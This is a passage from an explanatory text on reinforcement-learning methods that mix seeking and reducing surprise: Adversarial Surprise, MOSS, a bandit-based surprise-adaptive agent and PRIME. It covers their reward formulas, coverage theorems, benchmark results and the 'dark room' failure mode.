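The sum still rewards familiarity if b is larger than a, and surprise if a is larger. The agents in HauntedHouse could use both an exploration bonus and a reward for familiarity because the two measured different things.

Four designs combine seeking and reducing surprise in other ways. One alternates between two policies, one gives a single policy two sets of skills, one chooses whether to seek or reduce surprise in each episode, and one uses a single reward whose effect changes as the agent learns.

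### Two policies in one body

In Adversarial Surprise, the method of Fickinger and colleagues, an Explore policy and a Control policy take turns moving the same agent. Each acts for a fixed number of steps, such as 64 for Explore and 128 for Control in the Atari games. Both policies receive the last four observations, the current parameters of the density model and the step number.

As in SMiRL, the density model starts afresh in each episode. During Control's turn, the program adds up log p(o) and gives Control the total as its reward. Explore receives the negative of that total on the last step of its own turn. The two policies therefore play the game

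max over Explore, min over Control, of −E[Σ log p(o)]

where the sum covers only Control's turn. Explore gains nothing by finding a surprising place and enjoying it alone. It has to leave the agent somewhere from which Control will struggle to reach a calm place.

In practice, the program counts surprise only in the second half of Control's turn, so Control can pass through unfamiliar places on its way to a familiar one. Suppose Control has 32 steps, and the agent is among flickering lights that produce 2 bits of surprise per step. If Explore leaves it 10 steps from a dark room, Control arrives before the counting begins. If Explore leaves it 24 steps away, Control sees the lights for eight counted steps and receives a penalty of 16 bits.

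### What the coverage theorem guarantees

Fickinger and colleagues wanted an agent that explores without getting stuck in front of a noisy screen. They prove that an agent that only maximizes the entropy of its observations divides its time between states in proportion to 2^h, where h is the entropy in bits of the observations within a state. In the two-room example, it would spend four times as long with the random pictures as in the dark. It would spend 1,024 times as long in front of a screen with 10 bits of noise as in a silent room.

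For Adversarial Surprise, they prove that the agent covers the whole environment to within T steps, where T is the length of Control's turn. The theorem assumes that the agent can reach a dark room from every state in exactly T steps, with certainty, and that the return journey takes no more than T steps. It also assumes that no two states produce the same observation, and it scores only the last observation of each Control turn. The argument then goes as follows:

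1. Control can always finish its turn in a dark room, so it does.
2. Observations are equally predictable in all dark rooms. By the earlier decomposition of entropy, the only remaining variety comes from which dark room the agent ends up in.
3. Explore can therefore increase entropy only by making Control finish in different dark rooms.
4. Every state lies within T steps of a dark room, so the agent comes within T steps of every state.

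If the agent can wait, the "exactly T steps" condition is easy to meet, because the agent can reach a dark room early and stay there. The requirement that some dark room be within T steps of every starting point is harder to meet. In a large noisy building with one quiet cupboard, an agent at the far end might need more than T steps to reach the cupboard, and the guarantee would no longer apply.

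The guarantee also doesn't require the agent to visit every state. In the two-room example, the lit room is one step from the dark one, so an agent that never left the dark room would be within T steps of every state and would satisfy the theorem without exploring. Explore has an incentive to travel only when dark rooms are far enough apart that Control can't keep returning to the same one.

### Rooms, games and a locked door

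On the four-room maps where SMiRL agents stayed in empty rooms, the Adversarial Surprise agents visited all four rooms during training. They also visited more rooms per episode than SMiRL, RND or asymmetric self-play. The room counts for Adversarial Surprise cover whole episodes, including Explore's turns. In asymmetric self-play, one policy sets challenges by acting and another tries to copy or undo the result, and the flashing lights made it easy for the first policy to set impossible challenges.

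In Doom's TakeCover scenario, Fickinger and colleagues recorded where the agents went during the first 1,000 training steps. Only Adversarial Surprise covered the full width of the room, while RND missed both edges and SMiRL missed the right one. Adversarial Surprise also earned the highest game score there, although no agent received that score as a reward during training.

Fickinger and colleagues expected games to suit their method because exploring often brings progress, while dying sends the player unexpectedly back to the start. The method scored highest in three of the four Atari games (Berzerk, Assault and Space Invaders), and its agents learned to shoot enemies and hide behind barriers. SMiRL scored highest in Freeway. As before, the scores come only from each method's best three runs.

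The experiment that best shows the two policies adapting to each other used a noisy room and a dark room with a door between them. The agent began each episode in the noisy room. Control acted for 32 steps, then Explore for 32, then Control again for 32. The agent's behaviour developed in stages:

| Stage | Control's behaviour | Explore's response |
|---|---|---|
| Early | Moves at random | No settled strategy |
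| Middle | Finds the door and goes into the dark room | Returns to the noisy room and goes as far from the door as it can |
| Late | Enters the dark room and locks the door with a key | Has much more difficulty reaching the noise |

A SMiRL agent could also learn to walk into the dark room. Locking the door helps only because something will later try to remove the agent from the room. The experiment supports the claim that competition can produce longer-term planning, but the skill the agent learned was how to make the dark room more secure.

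In a similar map, Adversarial Surprise agents pressed a switch to stop the flashing lights about as often as SMiRL agents. They pressed it more often when the researchers cleared the density model's record after each pair of turns, which removed the reward for returning to places familiar from earlier in the episode.

The method requires a designer to choose the length of the turns in advance. In the gridworld, turns of 8 to 16 steps worked best. Hugessen and colleagues also warn that training two opposing policies can be unstable, because each policy's task changes whenever the other improves.

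### Two sets of skills

Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *A Mixture of Surprises for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, use one neural network both to seek surprise and to reduce it. Their method, MOSS, gives the policy a list of 64 numbers along with the state. Each list selects a "skill", a way of behaving that the agent keeps for 50 steps. Numbers between 0 and 1 select surprise-seeking skills, and numbers between −1 and 0 select surprise-reducing ones. The agent seeks surprise in the first half of each episode and reduces it in the second.

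MOSS has no density model. It takes a step from one state to the next, finds the most similar steps in a sample of the agent's experience, and calculates the average distance d to them. The reward is

log(1 + d) when seeking surprise, and −log(1 + d) when reducing it.

An unusual step with d = 3 earns 1.39 in the first half of the episode and loses 1.39 in the second. A common step with d = 0.1 earns or loses only about 0.10. The program measures these distances in a space that a neural network learns, so two states can count as similar without having nearly the same joint angles.

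Zhao and colleagues tested MOSS on URLB, a standard benchmark of 12 tasks for simulated robots. Each agent trained for 2 million steps without a task, then for 100,000 steps with a task reward. They ran each task with 12 seeds. The closest comparison is with contrastive intrinsic control, or CIC, which is the same method without the surprise-reducing skills. These are the mean scores over the four tasks for each robot:

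| Method used before task training | Two-legged walker | Four-legged robot | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOSS | 791 | 676 | 150 |
| CIC | 783 | 524 | 145 |
| RND | 554 | 648 | 102 |
| Adversarial Surprise, better of its two policies | 579 | 420 | 141 |

Across all tasks, the average of the middle half of the scores was 6% higher for MOSS than for CIC, and MOSS's shortfall from expert performance was 20% smaller. Nearly all of the improvement came from the four-legged robot, where pure novelty-seeking with RND also did well.

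Learning to reduce surprise seems to have improved the four-legged robot's surprise-seeking skills, though the experiments don't show why. Before any task training, the robot scored 370 for running and 767 for standing when it used those skills, compared with 248 and 493 for CIC, which learns only to seek surprise. When it used its surprise-reducing skills, it scored only 45 and 110.

On the walker, an uneven split worked better than an even one: seeking surprise 60% of the time raised the mean score from 791 to about 820. That makes sense for a robot in an environment where nothing happens unless it moves.

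Other tests support keeping the two aims separate. Performance on the walker fell sharply when Zhao and colleagues gave both aims the same range of skill numbers, so that the policy's input no longer showed which aim applied. When they disturbed the walker's actions at random 30% of the time, CIC's scores dropped, while those of MOSS hardly changed.

In Doom, MOSS outscored a version that only reduced surprise, by 510 to 462 in DefendTheLine and by 63,497 to 51,793 in TakeCover. The reported comparison doesn't include an agent that only sought surprise, so it can't show that both seeking and reducing surprise were necessary for MOSS's scores in these games.

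The main weakness of MOSS is that it switches between seeking and reducing surprise at a fixed point in each training episode. Zhao and colleagues motivate the method with a butler robot that does routine chores but might have to put out a fire. If the fire started in the first half of an episode, the robot would be practising how to find surprises. They also tried switching aims when the agent became more uncertain about the value of its skills. With this change, the four-legged robot's mean walking score rose from 635 to 758, but its standing score fell from 911 to 869, and the switching threshold needed tuning for different robots.

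### Choosing a direction for each episode

The surprise-adaptive agent of Hugessen and colleagues uses the SMiRL reward in some episodes and its negative in others. A bandit algorithm chooses between them. The name comes from one-armed bandits, or slot machines. A gambler with several machines must try each one enough to learn which pays best, without wasting too many plays on the others.

Before training, the program runs an agent that acts at random and records the average entropy of its density model at the end of an episode. Each training episode then has four stages:

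1. The bandit chooses whether to seek or reduce surprise. It favours the direction with the better average result so far, with a bonus for one it has seldom tried.
2. The policy receives the choice as an input and acts for the whole episode.
3. The program calculates the entropy of the density model fitted to that episode.
4. The bandit receives feedback according to how far this entropy is from the random agent's.

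For episode m, the feedback is

f = |H_m − H_random| / H_random

Suppose a random agent ends with an entropy of 40 bits. If seeking surprise raises the entropy to 42 bits, the feedback is 0.05. If reducing surprise lowers it to 10 bits, the feedback is 0.75, and the bandit will mostly choose to reduce surprise. Dividing by the random agent's entropy scales the feedback for both directions equally, so it changes how the feedback compares with the bonus for trying the neglected direction, but not which direction gets more feedback.

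The idea is that an agent acting at random isn't controlling anything, so a large departure from the random agent's entropy is a sign of control. This worked in the environments where one of the single-purpose agents had already done well. The adaptive agent learned to seek surprise in the maze and reduce it in Tetris. On the large Butterflies map, it reduced surprise and caught more than half of the butterflies. In each case, it had to learn whether to seek or reduce surprise without seeing the score.

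It also did well in two simplified MinAtar games, scoring close to an agent trained on the game's points in Freeway and having similar success in Breakout. In the original Atari version of Freeway, which uses screen images, it completed the game more often and scored slightly higher than the agent that only sought surprise, though the agent trained on points still scored highest. Hugessen and colleagues suggest that combining seeking and reducing surprise may produce behaviour that neither produces alone.

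The number of butterflies shows how the feedback can mislead the bandit. Hugessen and colleagues varied their density on the large map:

| Density of butterflies | What a random agent does | Direction the adaptive agent chose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very high or high | Catches many | Seeking surprise | Avoids butterflies |
| Medium or low | Leaves room for change either way | Alternates between the two | No settled behaviour |
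| Very low | Catches few | Reducing surprise | Catches almost all |

On a crowded map, avoiding every butterfly changes the total more than catching the ones a random agent would miss, so avoidance looks like greater control. On the small map, the adaptive agent also ended up avoiding butterflies. It had maximized the feedback, but the behavior that gives an agent the most influence isn't necessarily useful.

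In the MinAtar games where entropy doesn't track score (Seaquest, Space Invaders and Asterix), the bandit again found the direction with the larger effect, but this didn't lead to good play. A better bandit wouldn't solve this, because the feedback doesn't depend on how well the agent plays. Each choice also lasts a whole episode, so the agent can't calm a disturbance and then explore within the same episode. Hugessen and colleagues suggest more frequent switching as future work.

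### One reward that changes as the agent learns

Furutanpey and Dustdar object to switching between rewards because it changes what the learning algorithm is aiming for even when the environment stays the same. The objection is weaker for MOSS and the surprise-adaptive agent than it sounds, since both tell the policy which reward is in force. Still, their alternative, PRIME (July 2026), needs no rule for switching. It starts from expected free energy, leaves out preferences, and adds a penalty for randomness:

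U = information gain − λ × irreducible randomness

Information gain here means what the agent expects to learn about the rules by which its actions change the world. Irreducible randomness is the entropy of the next state that would remain if the agent knew those rules, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Expected surprise is the sum of these two quantities, so the formula can also be written

U = expected surprise − (1 + λ) × irreducible randomness

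PRIME therefore favours surprise that the agent can learn to predict and avoids surprise that it can't. With λ = 0.5, the value Furutanpey and Dustdar used for the penalty's weight in their experiments, the two-room example gives these scores in bits:

| Where the agent goes | Information gain | Irreducible randomness | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark room, already known | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lit room with an unknown card that never changes | 2 | 0 | 2 |
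| The same card, once known | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random pictures with unknown frequencies | 0.44 | 1.56 | −0.34 |
| Random pictures with known frequencies | 0 | 2 | −1 |

The agent goes to see the card, and afterwards has no preference between the card and the dark. It avoids random pictures even before it knows their frequencies, because the penalty for noise outweighs the information it would gain. It would look at them only if λ were below about 0.28. Furutanpey and Dustdar say that information gain dominates wherever the agent still has something to learn, but this depends on λ and on how noisy the observations are.

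Their working version reduces this problem by lowering the penalty when the next few steps should bring something new:

r = N − λ log(1 + [V − αN′]₊ / σ²)

N is the novelty of the current state and action. V estimates how much the outcome varies for reasons the agent can't predict, and N′ is the novelty expected over the next four steps. The brackets with a plus sign mean that negative results are set to zero. The constants λ, α and σ² were all 0.5. The program updates the formula's estimates only every 1,000 steps, so the learner has a stable target between updates, but the reward still changes with each update.

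### From information gain to counting visits

The theory measures novelty by how much five neural networks disagree in their predictions of future rewards. Greater disagreement presumably means the agent has more to learn. But the networks learned from closely related targets, and their disagreement soon fell to about 10⁻⁷ in Butterflies and even lower in the maze, too little to guide the agent.

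Furutanpey and Dustdar therefore relied on visit counts. If the agent has taken an action in a given situation n times, its novelty is

N = 0.405 × tanh²(1/√(n + 1))

This is 0.235 before the first visit (n = 0), 0.086 after 3 visits, and 0.004 after 99. The formula takes the larger of this value and the networks' disagreement, so in practice the count determines the novelty. Count-based bonuses are theoretically linked to information gain but are easier to calculate, because the agent doesn't need to know what it could learn.

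Counting requires deciding which situations are the same. In Butterflies, PRIME's count depends on the agent's position, its action and the number of butterflies left, but not on where the butterflies are. Furutanpey and Dustdar argue that the butterflies' random movement teaches the agent nothing, so it shouldn't count as novelty. However, each catch changes the number left, which gives the agent a new set of counts for every square. They report that this was the main source of novelty, so much of the agent's reason to catch butterflies came from how the designers chose to count.

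Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, show how far counts and information gain can diverge. They imagine a machine whose alarm will ring once after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, an agent can either play with a display that produces varied symbols by a known random rule or press a button that reveals whether the alarm will ever ring. If it presses the button, the display then goes blank. If it chooses the display, it can never get the button's answer, though it hears the alarm if it rings, whichever option it chose.

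The best policies are calculated exactly, so the result doesn't depend on how well an algorithm learns. Every policy that maximizes a count bonus on the symbols over 64 steps or more skips the informative button, as does every policy that maximizes discounted surprise under an accurate forecast. Policies that maximize information gain choose the button whenever later rewards count for less than earlier ones. Without such discounting, all policies tie at 2 bits over unlimited time, because an agent that only listens eventually gains the same average amount.

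That tie occurs because the delay can have infinitely many values. Viteri and colleagues prove that if there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent gives each a nonzero probability, total undiscounted information gain always ranks a strictly more informative policy higher. Their result supports the first term of PRIME's ideal formula more than the count that replaced it. PRIME counts positions and actions rather than symbols on a display, so the alarm example doesn't show that PRIME would skip the button.

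### How PRIME performed

Furutanpey and Dustdar included PRIME in their comparison on the small Butterflies map and repeated the comparison in a small maze with the same settings. The agents trained for 250,000 steps in Butterflies and 200,000 in the maze. The "best" columns show each run's highest average over 20 consecutive episodes, averaged across runs. The disagreement agent receives more reward when several learned models predict different outcomes.

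| Agent | Butterflies caught per episode | Best catch average, out of 6 | Best success rate in the maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRIME | 3.47 | 5.01 | 79% |
| RND | 3.26 | 4.32 | 100% |
| Disagreement | 1.72 | 2.99 | 100% |
| SMiRL | 2.71 | 3.94 | 1% |
| Trained on the task | 4.11 | 5.66 | 93% |

PRIME did well in both worlds without a rule for choosing between them. In Butterflies, it caught 1.42 times as many butterflies as going to the centre and waiting, the best strategy the researchers tried that ignored where the butterflies were. PRIME also beat RND there. But RND succeeded in both worlds and did better in the maze, although its reward has no penalty for randomness. These two tasks therefore don't show that an agent needs to combine seeking and reducing surprise.

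Furutanpey and Dustdar also do not test whether PRIME can resist a permanent source of noise. The butterflies disappear when the agent catches them, unlike a noisy television, which it could watch forever. The penalty was inactive in about 70% of training batches in Butterflies and 94% in the maze. Furutanpey and Dustdar acknowledge that showing active avoidance of noise would need another environment, and they leave a direct comparison with MOSS and the surprise-adaptive agent for later work.

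Removing parts of PRIME made little difference. With one network instead of five, which makes disagreement between networks impossible, it caught 3.29 butterflies per episode and reached a best maze success rate of 70%. Without the allowance for upcoming novelty, it caught 3.34 and reached 73%. Most of the tested differences were no longer statistically reliable after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. The results fit the view that PRIME's performance came mostly from visit counts.

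PRIME's success in the maze didn't last. Over the final 20 episodes, the agent reached the goal only 4% of the time. The other agents trained on intrinsic rewards also declined, while 14 of the 15 agents trained on the task kept reaching the goal. Furutanpey and Dustdar connect the decline to their theory. As the agent learns the environment, novelty approaches zero and the reward becomes

r = −λ log(1 + V/σ²)

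In a maze where nothing happens at random, V should also be zero everywhere. The agent then has no reason to go to the goal, to stand still or to do anything else.

### When nothing is left to learn

Furutanpey and Dustdar say that the dark-room problem doesn't arise for PRIME because the agent has no incentive to keep its own states the same. This is true in the maze, where walking in circles earns as much as standing still. But if one room contains random pictures and the other is always black, V is larger in the room with the pictures. Once the agent has learned the pictures' frequencies, it earns more in the dark room and has no reason to leave. In this example, the agent may explore the rest of the world first, but it still ends up in the dark room.

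A changing world might keep a PRIME agent active, but only if the agent keeps finding new rules. Suppose someone occasionally replaces the card in the lit room. The creature that used expected free energy went back regularly to check which card was there. PRIME assumes that the agent can observe the full state of the world, and rewards it only for learning how states change. Once the agent has learned how often the card changes and what can replace it, it gets no reward for seeing another replacement.

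The other three designs measure how varied the agent's experience is, so they don't depend on whether it has finished learning about its environment. An agent using one of them can still end up in the dark room, however. In the original two rooms, a surprise-adaptive agent would compare itself with a random agent that divides its time equally and has an entropy of 2 bits. The most varied behaviour possible would raise the entropy to 2.32 bits and give feedback of 0.16, while staying in the dark room would lower it to zero and give feedback of 1. The bandit would therefore choose to reduce surprise, and the agent would settle in the dark room.

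The surprise-adaptive agent kept exploring the maze because a random agent covers little of it, so exploring could add a lot of entropy. In a world small enough for random movement to cover thoroughly, seeking surprise adds little entropy, and doing nothing can appear to give the agent the most control.

During its reward-free training, MOSS would return to the dark for the second half of every episode and leave at the start of the next. It can't stay there permanently because its schedule rewards surprise again in each new episode. During task training, that schedule no longer sets the reward, and whether the agent stays in the dark depends on the task.

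Adversarial Surprise has no clock that guarantees such variety. Explore's reward depends on what Control experiences after Explore's turn. If Control can always return to the same dark room before the program starts counting surprise, Explore's actions don't affect its reward, so it has no reason to look for anything new. If Control has locked the door and Explore can't open it in time, the agent stays in the dark room during Explore's turns as well.
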